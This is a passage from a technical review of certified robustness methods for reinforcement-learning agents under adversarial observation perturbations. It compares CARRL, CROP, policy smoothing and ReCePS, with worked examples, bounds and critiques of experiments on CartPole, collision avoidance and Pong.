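Finding the best policy for the agent is harder. In an example with two states, A and B, the attacker can show the agent either state, whichever one it is actually in. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B, action 2 does the reverse, and the episode ends after one action.

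| Policy | Return in A under attack | Return in B under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the observation (greedy) | 0 | 0 |
| Always take action 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always take action 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |

No policy is best in both states, because a return of 1 in A requires taking action 1 after every observation, and doing so gives a return of 0 in B. No deterministic policy does at least as well as the coin toss in both states either. Zhang and colleagues prove with a three-state example that both problems can arise, whereas an ordinary decision process always has a deterministic policy that is best from every state. Their proof covers policies that use only the latest observation.

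Under attack, improving the action in one state can make another state worse. This never happens in ordinary learning, where an algorithm improves one state at a time. Suppose the agent starts with the coin toss and then decides always to take action 1 when it observes A. Its return in A stays at 0.5 because the attacker shows B there instead, but its return in B drops from 0.5 to zero because the attacker now shows A.

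A rule that maximises one-step worst cases is therefore not guaranteed to be optimal over an episode. With ordinary Q-values, it ignores later attacks, as at the fork. Replacing these with attacked values would help there, but attacked values depend on the policy, so changing the rule changes the values it relies on. The rule also never randomises. In the two-state example, the worst-case values tie at 0, and CARRL's policy matches the second or third row of the table. The designer has to decide which starting states matter. For example, if the episode starts in A 70% of the time, always taking action 1 is best.

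Zhang and colleagues also bound how much an attack can cost. The loss is at most

$$2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max} \, D,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in size and $D$ is the largest change in the agent's action probabilities (in total variation distance) that an allowed perturbation can cause in any state. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards up to 1, the factor before $D$ is 19,802. A DQN's action probabilities are all 0 or 1, so $D$ is 1 as soon as one action can flip anywhere, and the bound then allows a loss of 19,802 in a task worth at most 100. The result is useful as a reason to train agents whose actions rarely change, which is the idea behind the SA-DQN training method.

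### Certifying that actions stay the same

If an attack changes no action in a deterministic task, the agent visits the same states and collects the same reward. *CROP* certifies actions by randomised smoothing, which researchers first used for image classifiers. At each step, the agent adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of its observation, averages each action's Q-values over the copies, and takes the action with the highest average. However irregular the network is, the average cannot change quickly as the observation moves. If $\bar Q_1$ and $\bar Q_2$ are the two highest averages, and all Q-values lie between $V_{\min}$ and $V_{\max}$, the action stays the same for every perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm below

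$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\bar Q_1 - V_{\min}}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}\right) - \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\bar Q_2 - V_{\min}}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}\right)\right],$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

For example, if Q-values range from 0 to 100, the two averages are 60 and 50, and $\sigma = 0.1$, the radius is about 0.013. But the agent has to estimate the averages from samples. With 10,000 samples and 95% confidence, each estimate may be off by about 1.2% of the range, which reduces the radius to less than 0.010. If the estimates differ by less than 2.4% of the range, the method cannot certify any radius. A larger $\sigma$ increases the factor in front of the radius formula but also brings the two averages closer together, so the best $\sigma$ depends on the task.

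In Pong, the radius grows as the ball approaches the agent's paddle and shrinks sharply after the opponent has missed, when no move matters. Many of the action changes that an attacker can cause most easily are therefore harmless, and a guarantee that no action changes is stricter than the agent needs.

### Searching every possible episode

*CROP* uses a tree search to allow for changed actions. At each state, the search computes which actions an attack of size $\epsilon$ could induce and follows each one to the next state. The lowest total reward on any branch is a lower bound on the total reward under any attack that stays within $\epsilon$ at each step. The search then raises $\epsilon$ to the next value at which a new action becomes possible and adds the new branches. If rewards are never negative, it can abandon a branch once its reward reaches the lowest total found so far.

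This bound holds even if the attacker adapts to what the agent does. However, it covers only one starting state, and computing it requires a deterministic simulator that can return to earlier states. With two actions, the number of branches can double at every step, reaching $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ after 10 steps and about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$ after 200. In practice, the search took from a few hours to five days.

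The statistical confidence shrinks as the search grows. Each certified radius holds with 95% probability, so a bound that relies on $N$ states in which an attack is possible holds with probability $0.95^N$, which is 60% for 10 such states and 8% for 50. *CROP* defends this figure by arguing that attackers can usually perturb only a few steps, but its threat model lets the attacker perturb every step.

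The CartPole test in *CROP* compares nine agents, including CARRL with an $\ell_2$ allowance of 0.1. The agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright and earns 1 point per step. The certified radii come from 10 episodes of up to 200 steps, with $\sigma$ from 0.001 to 0.1 and 10,000 noise samples per step. The agents are indistinguishable at low noise, but CARRL does better than the others as $\sigma$ increases. At $\sigma = 0.1$, the plotted radii reach roughly 0.08, equivalent to an error of 8 centimetres in the cart's position or 4.6 degrees in the pole's angle if the whole error falls on one of them.

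The tree search test shortened the episode to 10 steps, so the highest possible score was 10. The plotted bounds run from about 7 to 10 for attacks up to about 0.1 per step. For moderate attacks, they equal the agents' scores under a PGD attack, so no better bound is possible there. The agent trained with RADIAL sometimes had a higher certified reward than CARRL. However, 10 steps is a twentieth of the full game, and the pole may already be falling when the shortened episode ends.

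In a simulated highway task, CARRL did better at low noise and RADIAL did better at high noise. All these results apply to smoothed versions of the agents, so they provide no certificate for an agent that runs CARRL on the raw observation.

### Certifying reward from noisy episodes

An approach that needs less computation treats the whole episode as one random experiment. The agent adds a single noise sample to each observation and acts on the result. The designer plays many such episodes without an attacker, records the returns, and calculates how far an attack could shift them.

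*CROP* derives two bounds of this kind. For an attack of size $\epsilon$ at each of $H$ steps, the combined perturbation has an $\ell_2$ norm of at most $\epsilon\sqrt{H}$. The bound on the mean return subtracts

$$\frac{J_{\max}-J_{\min}}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\epsilon\sqrt{H}$$

from the mean without attack, where $J_{\max}$ and $J_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible returns. In CartPole with 200 steps, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, it subtracts 226 points from a score that cannot exceed 200. The published CartPole bounds on the mean fall to about −300, although no episode can score below zero.

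The percentile bound avoids the factor $J_{\max}-J_{\min}$. The median return under attack is at least the return at percentile

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.5) - \frac{\epsilon\sqrt{H}}{\sigma}\right)$$

of the episodes without attack. With the same numbers, this is about the 8th percentile. If 95% of the noisy episodes last all 200 steps, the certified median is 200.

The proofs of both bounds assume that the attacker fixes its perturbations in advance, so *CROP* acknowledges that the bounds do not hold against an attacker who adapts during the episode. An attack fixed in advance shifts the bell curve of noisy observations without changing its shape. If the attacker instead chooses later perturbations based on the agent's earlier noise, the shape changes too, and the standard proof fails.

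### Policy smoothing and the adaptive attacker

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, solve this problem. Their attacker sees all earlier states, actions and noisy observations, as well as the current state, before choosing each perturbation $\delta_t$. It has one budget $B$ for the episode:

$$\sqrt{\|\delta_1\|_2^2 + \|\delta_2\|_2^2 + \dots} \;\le\; B.$$

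An attacker can therefore save its budget for the moments that matter, such as when the ball is near the paddle in Pong. If the noisy agent reaches some total reward with probability $p$ when nobody attacks, it still reaches that reward under attack with probability at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right).$$

The proof first shows that an attacker gains nothing by randomising. It then considers an attack that spends the whole budget on one component of the first observation, and shows that in the worst possible task this attack pushes this probability at least as low as any adaptive attack can in any task. Under the one-component attack, the noisy observations follow a bell curve of unchanged shape, so the classical argument applies. Kumar and colleagues also construct a task and a policy for which the bound is exact, so improving it requires assumptions about the task.

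Setting $B = \epsilon\sqrt{H}$ in this theorem gives the percentile bound from *CROP*, now valid against an adaptive attacker.

To bound the mean score, Kumar and colleagues play 10,000 noisy episodes and record the share that exceeds each possible score. They allow for sampling error, use the formula to reduce each share, and add up the results. Suppose a CartPole agent lasts all 200 steps in 95% of noisy episodes and the remaining 5% count as zero. Ignoring sampling error, the guaranteed mean falls from 190 without attack to 148 for $B = \sigma$, 72 for $B = 2\sigma$ and 18 for $B = 3\sigma$.

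For CartPole, Kumar and colleagues trained DQNs with noise and tested one version that used the last five observations and another that used only the latest. The attacker could alter each observation only once, when it arrived, and the altered version stayed in the agent's memory. To test an agent without the defence, they used an attack that altered observations only when this could make the agent lose enough Q-value. In CartPole and Pong, the undefended agent scored less under this attack than the smoothed agent's guaranteed minimum against any attack. The smoothed agent scored well above that minimum when attacked, but they could not tell whether the guarantee was loose or their attack on the smoothed agent was weak.

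Their Pong result is for a single point, which takes about 100 steps. They found that the certificates do not scale with the length of a full game.

A total budget of $\sigma$ also allows only $0.07\sigma$ per step when spread evenly over 200 steps. A sensor that may be wrong by 0.1 at every step needs $B \approx 1.41$, and $\sigma$ would have to be about as large for a useful guarantee. For a pole angle in radians, that is noise of about 80 degrees. Policy smoothing therefore suits an attacker who can interfere only occasionally, while CARRL's limit on each observation better describes a faulty sensor.

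Kumar and colleagues fairly criticise CARRL for guaranteeing only the network's estimate of the Q-value at each step, whereas their own guarantee concerns the true reward. Policy smoothing doesn't need accurate Q-values because it measures returns by playing the game, but it does need either a simulator that matches the real task or thousands of real episodes.

### Bounding the mean directly

*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, introduces ReCePS, which certifies the same kind of noisy agent but bounds the mean return in one optimisation. ReCePS computes how much an attack can change the probabilities of the possible episodes, then finds the lowest mean return for any set of probabilities within that distance of the original. These sets are easier to search than the attacks themselves and include every set an attack can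 produce, so the result is a valid lower bound. According to Li and colleagues, the method also covers $\ell_1$ limits and limits on the number of altered components.

The size of the set depends on the noise. For an $\ell_1$ budget $\epsilon$, Li and colleagues show that an attack on the first observation can shift at most

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{2\sigma}\right) - 1$$

of the total probability. With $\sigma = 0.2$, this is 20% for $\epsilon = 0.1$, 68% for $\epsilon = 0.4$ and 99% for $\epsilon = 1$. If returns lie between 0 and 200, the mean can therefore fall by at most 39 points in the first case, while in the last almost nothing remains guaranteed.

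Li and colleagues extended ReCePS to designers who care about bad episodes more than the average. They replace the mean of the return $X$ by

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta X}\right], \qquad \beta < 0,$$

which is approximately the mean plus $\beta/2$ times the variance. For example, a policy that returns 1 in 90% of episodes and 0 in the rest has a mean of 0.9, but at $\beta = -0.6$ it is worth about 0.87. A policy that always returns 0.88 is then preferable. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the measure becomes the ordinary mean.

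They trained agents with different values of $\beta$ for CartPole and for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and certified each agent for the mean and for three degrees of risk aversion. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 in CartPole and 0.05 in Lunar Lander, and the budgets ranged from 0 to 1. Risk-averse training generally raised the certified bounds, most clearly at large budgets. In Lunar Lander, the certified bounds for the mean improved as the $\beta$ used in training went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. The bounds in CartPole rose and fell in a similar way.

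The largest budgets in these tests are hard to interpret. In Lunar Lander, the formula for $\ell_1$ attacks allows 95% of the probability to shift at a budget of 0.2. At that budget and above, the bound depends almost entirely on the worst returns. Risk-averse training improves those returns, which probably explains much of its advantage at large budgets.

In a third task, a machine wears out through ten levels. Maintenance costs 5 at the last level and 2 at any earlier level. The best policy repairs the machine when wear passes a threshold. Risk-averse training lowers that threshold, so a slightly wrong reading of a worn machine is less likely to prevent a repair. At $\beta = -0.8$, the agent repaired so early that the extra cost outweighed this benefit, and the certified bound fell.

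Li and colleagues' derivation assumes that the attacker perturbs only the first observation, which isn't justified for every norm they include. The theorem on policy smoothing justifies it for $\ell_2$ budgets, and therefore for $\ell_1$ budgets, which never allow a larger $\ell_2$ perturbation than an $\ell_2$ budget of the same size. They tested only these two norms but state the method for every finite $p \ge 1$. Above $p = 2$, spreading the attack over more steps can make it stronger. With $p = 4$, an attack spread evenly over 200 steps can have an $\ell_2$ norm almost four times that of a one-step attack with the same budget.

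### What each certificate covers

| Certificate | What it bounds | Policy it covers | Limit on the attack | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of sub-optimality certificates | Expected loss of return, if the Q-values are exact | CARRL itself | Per step | Milliseconds per decision on small networks |
| Smoothed action radius | Perturbation that leaves one action unchanged | Average over many noisy copies | Per step | 2 to 9 seconds per decision |
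| Tree search | Lowest return from one starting state | Average over many noisy copies | Per step | Hours to five days in advance, plus 2 to 9 seconds per decision |
| Percentile bound | Median or other percentile of return | One noise sample per step | Per step | Usually under 3 hours in advance |
| Policy smoothing | Probability of reaching a given return, and mean return | One noise sample per step | Total over the episode | 10,000 episodes in advance |
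| ReCePS | Mean return | One noise sample per step | Total over the episode | Sampled episodes and a convex optimisation in advance |
| Risk-sensitive bound | Mean return adjusted for risk | One noise sample per step | Total over the episode | As for ReCePS |

*CROP* reports times for its three methods on graphics cards with 10,000 samples. The last four methods add almost nothing to the time per decision, because the agent draws only one noise sample. A robot that must act every 20 milliseconds could not average over 10,000 copies at the speeds *CROP* reports.

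Only the summed certificate covers CARRL as Everett and colleagues define it, and it needs exact Q-values and very tight bounds. A designer could get a guarantee on real returns by adding noise to each observation before CARRL processes it, because Kumar and colleagues' theorem holds for any policy. CARRL's allowance would then have to cover the added noise as well as the attack, and the extra caution could lower the returns that the guarantee is calculated from.

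## Tests on CartPole, collision avoidance and Pong

The group that developed CARRL tested it on three simulated tasks. In 2019, Lütjens and colleagues tested it on steering past a pedestrian and balancing a pole. Everett and colleagues tested it on both tasks again and added the Atari game Pong, in a paper submitted in March 2020 and last revised in January 2021. In each test, the researchers trained a DQN on correct observations, then falsified its observations and measured the agent's performance at different robustness allowances. The baseline was the plain DQN, which is the same as CARRL with an allowance of zero.

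The table gives the set-ups in the later paper.

| | CartPole | Collision avoidance | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain part of the observation | All four components | The other agent's position (two components) | Height of the ball on the screen |
| Actions | 2 | 11 | 6 |
| Network | Two layers of 4 units | Two layers of 64 units | Three convolutional and two fully connected layers |
| False observations | Targeted attack or uniform noise | Targeted attack or uniform noise | Ball moved down by up to 7 pixels |
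| Runs per setting | 200 | 500 (100 on each of 5 seeds) | 50 games |
| Lowest Q-value of each action | Certified lower bound | Certified lower bound | Exact minimum |

### The targeted fast-gradient attack

The ideal attacker finds an observation that makes the greedy agent take the worst action for the true state. An exact search takes a lot of computation, and such an observation may not exist within the limit. Both papers therefore use the targeted fast gradient sign method, an approximation from work on image classifiers.

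The attacker knows the network and the true state $s_0$. It first finds the action $a_w$ with the lowest Q-value in $s_0$. It then turns the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax and measures how far the network is from choosing $a_w$:

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log \frac{e^{Q(s,a_w)}}{\sum_j e^{Q(s,a_j)}}.$$

The loss is small when $a_w$ has a high probability, so the attacker takes one step that lowers it:

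$$s_{\text{adv}} = s_0 - \epsilon_{\text{adv}} \circ \operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_s \mathcal{L}(s_0)\big).$$

Every uncertain component moves by its full limit unless its gradient is exactly zero, so the false observation normally lies at a corner of the box around the true state.

The attack that Huang and colleagues used in 2017 pushes the network away from its top-ranked action without aiming at a particular replacement. With two actions, as in CartPole, this attack and the targeted one move the observation in the same direction, because making one action less likely makes the other more likely. With 11 headings, the attacks can differ, because an untargeted attack may only shift the agent to a neighbouring heading that is almost as good, while the targeted attack pushes it towards the worst heading.

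In the two-action example, suppose the true state is 0.4 and the attack size is 0.9. Action 1 is worse there, worth 0.8 against action 2's 1.4, so the attacker wants the agent to take it. Raising $s$ would widen action 2's lead and increase the loss, so the attacker lowers $s$ by 0.9 and the agent observes −0.5. The greedy agent then takes action 1.

A single-step attack can also miss an easy success. If the true state is −0.2, action 2 is the worse action, and any reading above 0.25 would make the greedy agent take it. But both Q-values are flat at −0.2, so the gradient is zero and the attack leaves the observation unchanged. Everett and colleagues mention PGD and ZOO, which estimates gradients from the network's outputs, as possible alternatives, but report no results for either.

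The tests with noise add an independent random error to each uncertain component, drawn uniformly between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$.

### CartPole

The agent in CartPole observes the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. An episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees from vertical or after 200 steps. The score is the number of steps in the episode.

| Test | DQN, correct observations | DQN, false observations | CARRL, false observations |
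|---|---|---|---|
| Lütjens and colleagues, noise of 0.25 | 199 | 141 | 180 (allowance 0.05) |
| Everett and colleagues, attack of 0.075 | 200 | 105 | 200 (allowance 0.1) |
| Everett and colleagues, noise of 0.5 | 200 | 145 | Plotted only |

In the 2019 test, CARRL recovered 39 of the 58 points lost to noise. In the later test, it recovered everything lost to the attack. Episodes last at most 200 steps, so an average of 200 means that practically all 200 runs reached the end.

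The two papers' results should not be pooled. The later DQN scored slightly higher at a noise level of 0.5 than the earlier one did at 0.25, so they probably differed in how well they tolerated noise. Lütjens and colleagues also do not state how many CartPole runs they averaged.

A targeted attack of 0.075 lowered the later DQN's score by 95 points, while uniform noise of up to 0.5 lowered it by 55. Noise of that size puts the angle reading off by more than 12 degrees on 58% of steps, so the agent often sees a fallen pole when the real one is upright. But the errors at successive steps are independent, and the agent can correct a wrong push at the next step, whereas the attack errs in the harmful direction every time.

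The single-decision guarantee applies to the attack test but almost never to the 2019 noise test. With an allowance of 0.1 and an attack of 0.075, the true state always lies in the agent's ball. With noise of 0.25 and an allowance of 0.05, each component's error has a 20% chance of falling within the allowance. All four do so with probability $0.2^4 = 0.0016$, or about one step in 600, so most 200-step episodes would contain no such step. The guarantee therefore does not explain the improvement from 141 to 180, which is an empirical finding about a cautious rule.

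#### One limit for four different units

Both papers stress that CARRL can give each component its own allowance, but the CartPole tests use the same number for all four. The comparisons below show how large these errors are relative to the task, using the CartPole simulator's usual settings. With these settings, an episode also ends if the cart moves 2.4 metres from the centre, and one push changes the cart's speed by about 0.2 metres per second and the pole's angular speed by about 0.3 radians per second.

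| Component | Error of 0.075 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Cart position | 7.5 cm | 3% of the distance to the edge |
| Cart velocity | 0.075 m/s | 38% of the change from one push |
| Pole angle | 4.3 degrees | 36% of the failure angle |
| Pole angular velocity | 4.3 degrees per second | 26% of the change from one push |

The attack is thus small for the cart's position but large for the pole's angle, where it far exceeds the error of an ordinary sensor. A test based on real sensors would use different limits for the four components. The results could be better or worse, because the attacker could change the angle less but the agent would also need to be less cautious about it.

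The CartPole network is so small that certified bounds are not really necessary. Its eight hidden units allow at most $2^8 = 256$ on-off patterns, so a computer could find the exact minimum of each action's Q-value by solving a small linear program for each pattern. Comparing CARRL with the exact rule on this task would have shown how many decisions the loose bounds change, but neither paper reports one.

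### Collision avoidance

In the collision-avoidance task, a robot has to reach a goal without hitting one other agent, which represents a pedestrian. The robot moves at a constant 1 metre per second and can change its heading by up to 30 degrees in either direction, in steps of 6 degrees. It observes its goal, both agents' sizes, and the other agent's position and velocity. Only the other agent's position is uncertain, so the allowance is zero for every other component of the observation.

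Everett and colleagues trained the DQN for 400,000 steps, during which the other agent sometimes stood still, sometimes walked straight ahead, and sometimes helped avoid a collision. In the main tests, it always walked straight to its goal at constant speed, so the robot had to do all the avoiding. The attack size went up to 0.23 metres and the noise to 0.5 metres, or 0.55 in the 2019 paper. For comparison, each agent has a radius of 0.5 metres in an example from Lütjens and colleagues.

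Both papers give the results mainly as plots. With the plain DQN, larger attacks and larger noise led to many more collisions and lower reward. Increasing the allowance reduced collisions under both kinds of perturbation. Reward also rose as the allowance grew to about 0.1 metres, most steeply under the largest perturbations. At larger allowances, reward eventually fell sharply because the robot kept away from the other agent and failed to reach its goal. Lütjens and colleagues found that, without any perturbation, CARRL reduced reward only marginally at small allowances.

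Collisions and reward can move in different directions because of how the task assigns reward. Running out of time earns nothing, so without discounting the average reward is

$$\text{share of runs that reach the goal} - 0.25 \times \text{share of runs that end in a collision}.$$

Suppose one robot reaches the goal in 80% of runs and collides in the other 20%, for an average reward of 0.75. A more cautious robot that reaches the goal in 70% of runs, collides in 5% and runs out of time in 25% has a quarter as many collisions but a lower average reward, about 0.69. Under this scoring, replacing one goal with a timeout lowers the total reward as much as replacing four collisions with timeouts raises it. A designer who considers a collision much worse than a delay would therefore choose a larger allowance than the one that maximises reward in these plots.

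The sample is large enough to detect moderate changes in the collision rate. If 20% of 500 runs end in a collision, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points. But the five seeds change only the agents' starting positions, goals and sizes, not the trained network.

The best allowance increased with the attack size. For noise, Lütjens and colleagues found no such relationship, and Everett and colleagues found a weaker one than for attacks. Both papers suggest the reason is that the attack puts the observation on the edge of the ball, while most noisy observations fall inside it. An allowance equal to the noise limit would therefore prepare the agent for errors that rarely occur.

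As in CartPole, some of the improvement occurred where the guarantee does not apply. With an allowance of 0.1 metres, CARRL earned more reward than the plain DQN under an attack of 0.23 metres. When the attack moves a coordinate by the full 0.23 metres, the true position lies outside the agent's ball. The extra distance that CARRL keeps from the other agent can still prevent a collision, but is not guaranteed to.

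Everett and colleagues compared CARRL with an agent that used linear-programming bounds, running 60 episodes. The two agents chose the same action on more than 99% of steps when the allowance was below 0.1 metres, and their rewards were similar. CARRL did slightly better when the allowance was too small for the attack and slightly worse when it was too large, as if its looser bounds slightly increased the allowance.

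#### Comparison with a wider pedestrian

Everett and colleagues also use two example observations to compare CARRL's certified bounds with the Q-values that result from treating the other agent as wider than it is. In both examples, widening the agent gave lower values than the certified bounds for the two headings they plot, and they conclude that widening is more conservative.

This comparison does not show that widening leads to worse decisions. The robot chooses a heading by comparing Q-values, so if widening lowers them all by the same amount, its choice stays the same. A fairer test would run a robot with the wider pedestrian through the same 500 episodes and count its collisions and the goals it reaches, but neither paper reports one.

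### An agent that tries to collide

In a variant of the task, Everett and colleagues gave the robot correct observations but let the other agent try to hit it. A coefficient $\lambda$ controls the other agent's behaviour. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the agent does half the work of avoiding a collision, and at $\lambda = 0$ it walks straight to its goal. At negative values, it decides once a second whether to attack by heading for the robot's predicted position, which it does with probability $|\lambda|$, or to continue towards its own goal.

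The robot had never met a hostile agent in training, so it had more collisions when the other agent attacked more often. A larger allowance reduced the number of collisions. Against every hostile agent, the allowance that gave the highest reward was above zero, and it tended to be larger for stronger opponents. The gain in reward was smaller than in the tests with false positions. CARRL made little difference when the other agent cooperated. Each setting again used 100 test cases on each of five seeds.

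The allowance has a different role in this variant. The robot knows exactly where the other agent is but acts as if the agent might be closer, so it keeps a greater distance and has more time to react. The certificate does not cover the danger that the other agent behaves in ways not seen in training. It limits the loss in terms of the network's Q-values, which assume that other agents behave as they did in training. A Q-value of 0.9 for passing in front of a pedestrian is unreliable if the pedestrian will turn and run at the robot.

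### Pong

For Pong, Everett and colleagues used a standard image-based DQN. Their attacker edits the image directly instead of using the targeted gradient attack. In each of the four frames the agent sees, the attacker finds the ball by its brightness and moves it down by a fixed number of pixels, from 0 to 7, keeping it inside the playing area. The screen is 210 pixels high, so 7 pixels are about 3% of its height. An agent that acts as if the image were accurate holds its paddle too low and misses the ball.

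To choose an action, CARRL considers every position the ball could have had before the attack, within its allowance. With an allowance of 3 pixels, these are the position shown and the positions 1, 2 and 3 pixels higher. CARRL runs the network on all four versions and finds each action's exact minimum Q-value, so it always takes the robust-optimal action. An allowance of 7 pixels requires eight passes through the network, which can run in parallel.

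A game of Pong ends when one player has 21 points, and the score is the difference between the two players' points. Everett and colleagues played 50 games for each combination of attack size and allowance. The plain DQN's score fell as the attack grew. Increasing the allowance generally raised the score until the allowance roughly equaled the attack size, then lowered it.

The Pong test supports a narrower conclusion than that of Everett and colleagues, who take the result as a sign that their approach can work on tasks with large inputs. The network has 28,224 inputs, but only one number is uncertain, the distance by which the attacker moved the ball. The agent is also designed with the knowledge that the attacker moves only the ball, always downwards, and by the same distance in all four frames. If the attacker could choose a separate downward shift for each frame, an allowance of 7 pixels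 would require $8^4 = 4{,}096$ versions of the observation. With upward shifts as well, it would require $15^4 = 50{,}625$. If the attacker could change every pixel slightly, as in the attacks of 2017, enumeration would be impossible.

The test therefore shows that maximin can help an image-based agent when the designer knows the form of the attack. It provides no evidence about certified bounds on a network of this size, because the agent did not use them.

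### Weaknesses of the original tests

In CartPole and collision avoidance, the attack targets the greedy rule at every allowance. It is well matched to the plain DQN, but CARRL's choices differ more from the greedy ones as the allowance grows. Some of the improvement at larger allowances may come from this mismatch.

An adaptive attack would have been easy to try in CartPole. CARRL takes 0.68 milliseconds per decision, so an attacker could test 1,000 random observations at each step in 0.68 seconds and give CARRL the one that makes it take the worse action. A 200-step episode would take a little over two minutes. Random search might miss the strongest attack, but it would not depend on the gradient of a decision rule that CARRL doesn't use.

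The best results also depend on choosing the allowance after seeing the scores. The average of 200 in CartPole comes from an allowance of 0.1 against an attack of 0.075. A designer who does not know the attack size has to choose one allowance in advance and accept its results at every attack size, including zero. In the tests, the best allowance was usually close to the attack size, but this helps only if the designer can estimate that size. Everett and colleagues leave open how an agent could adjust its allowance during use without losing its guarantees.

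Repeated runs in these tests measure the variation between episodes, but not between networks. Two DQNs trained the same way and with similar scores can have quite different Q-values in states they seldom visit, and CARRL takes its minimum over such states. An allowance that works for one network may therefore be too large for another. Training ten networks per task and testing each at the same allowances would have measured the variation between networks.

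Neither paper compares CARRL with an agent trained to resist attacks, so the tests show only that it can improve on an undefended DQN. All the tests took place in simulation. Lütjens and colleagues planned experiments on robot hardware, but the later paper contains none.

### Independent tests

Belaire and colleagues' test of CARRL is the most informative one by another group because they trained an attacker against CARRL itself. This makes the attacker adaptive, although it may not have found the strongest attack. In the driving tasks, it slightly shifts the position of a nearby vehicle, and in the Atari games, it shifts the whole picture up or down by several pixels.

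CARRL held up well in Bank Heist, but on the simulated highway it scored only 1.2 points more than the plain DQN under the learned attacker. The published spreads are 15.4 for CARRL and 35.4 for the DQN. If these are standard deviations over the 50 seeds that Belaire and colleagues used, the standard error of the difference is about 5.5 points, so the 1.2-point lead could easily be due to chance.

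The highway task resembles the original collision-avoidance task, because in both the attacker falsifies the position of another road user. CARRL's poor result there suggests that its success against the targeted attack may not carry over to an attacker who adapts to CARRL. But Belaire and colleagues also gave their attacker a radius about 20% larger than the one their own method used in training. If CARRL's allowance matched that training radius, the true state could lie outside the ball CARRL considers.

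Belaire and colleagues also tested two attacks that are timed selectively and planned several steps ahead. As these attacks became stronger or more frequent, agents trained to keep their actions unchanged failed more often, while CARRL kept some of its robustness. The team's own methods did better than both.

*CROP*, the other independent test, covers only a smoothed version of CARRL. Neither study repeats the original experiments, and nobody appears to have published a replication. On an undated project page, *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep RL*, Everett and Lütjens describe their software as "under release review". A replication could still use CartPole, Pong and the group's collision-avoidance simulator, which are all publicly available.

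### Work in 2025 and 2026

There also appears to be no published study from 2025 or 2026 that applies CARRL to a new task or designs a new attack on it. Li and colleagues describe the rule in their 2026 review of earlier methods, but their own experiments certify smoothed agents trained to avoid risk. A literature search for CARRL can also turn up *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026), which uses the acronym for Criticality-Aware Robust Reinforcement Learning, a different method that trains a driving agent and an attacker in turn. Its tests on a left turn at a simulated junction do not evaluate choosing actions by certified bounds.

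Recent work on robust agents has focused on training. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains policies to have larger certified radii, and reports certified expected returns up to twice those of the methods it is compared with. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) trains robust DQNs for Atari games and tests them against attacks of increasing size. In Road Runner, one version of the earlier SA-DQN method scored 46,372 without an attack and 44,960 under the smallest attack, but 20,910 and 3,074 under larger ones, so a test at only the smallest size would have made the agent look almost immune.

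*RoAd-RL* (2026) argues that research on attacks against reinforcement learning still lacks a widely adopted benchmark. Its software library lets researchers combine any agent, attack, defence and robustness measure, and run them at several attack sizes and with several random seeds. Testing CARRL in such a framework would compare it with newer defences under the same attacks, which the original experiments did not do.

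## Why a larger allowance first helps and then hurts

In all three CARRL tests, reward under attack rose until the allowance roughly matched the attack size, then fell steeply. With correct observations, there was no lost reward to recover, and reward in collision avoidance stayed almost level at small allowances before it also fell.

### The same curve in the two-action example

The two-action example gives a curve of this shape with exact worst-case values and Q-values that are correct by definition. For allowances $\epsilon$ of at least 1/6, the robust agent takes action 1 only when it observes a state of at most $1/3 - \epsilon$. Suppose the true state is uniform between −3 and 3, the noise is uniform between −0.9 and 0.9, and the adaptive attacker can move the observation by up to 0.9. The table shows the average Q-value the agent loses at one decision, compared with the best action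 in the true state.

| Allowance | Correct observations | Noise | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 0 | 0.073 | 0.399 |
| 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.067 | 0.353 |
| 0.5 | 0.049 | 0.073 | 0.276 |
| 0.7 | 0.082 | 0.091 | 0.259 |
| 0.9 | 0.115 | 0.118 | 0.268 |
| 1.5 | 0.215 | 0.215 | 0.365 |
| 2.0 | 0.299 | 0.299 | 0.449 |

With correct observations, the loss is tiny at small allowances because caution changes only close decisions. At an allowance of 0.2, the agent departs from the greedy choice only between 0.133 and 0.25, where action 1 leads by less than 0.47. At larger allowances, it also gives up action 1 in states where it is worth 1 more.

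Under attack, the loss is smallest at an allowance of about 0.73. From about 0.98 upward, the attacker can no longer make the agent take action 1 when action 2 is better, so raising the allowance further prevents no more of these errors. Above about 1.7, the robust agent loses more than the greedy agent does under the same attack.

### Two separate trade-offs

A designer has to trade off reward when observations are correct against reward when they are false. In the example, an allowance of 0.7 lowers reward by 0.082 per decision when nobody attacks and raises it by 0.140 when somebody does, so it raises average reward only if the attacker interferes with more than 37% of decisions. An allowance of 0.2 helps less under attack, but it lowers reward so little otherwise that it raises the average once the attacker interferes with more than about 9% of decisions.

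The other trade-off remains even if an attack is certain. For an attack of a given size, an allowance can be too small to prevent the worst mistakes or so large that the agent gives up good actions for no benefit. To choose an allowance between these extremes, the designer needs to know how large the attacks are, whereas the first trade-off depends on how often they happen.

Training against attacks raises the same difficulty. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* fine-tuned policies for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, each against false observations of one fixed size. Each policy did well against attacks of the size it was trained on, but its robustness did not transfer well to much smaller or larger ones.

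### The price of caution with exact values

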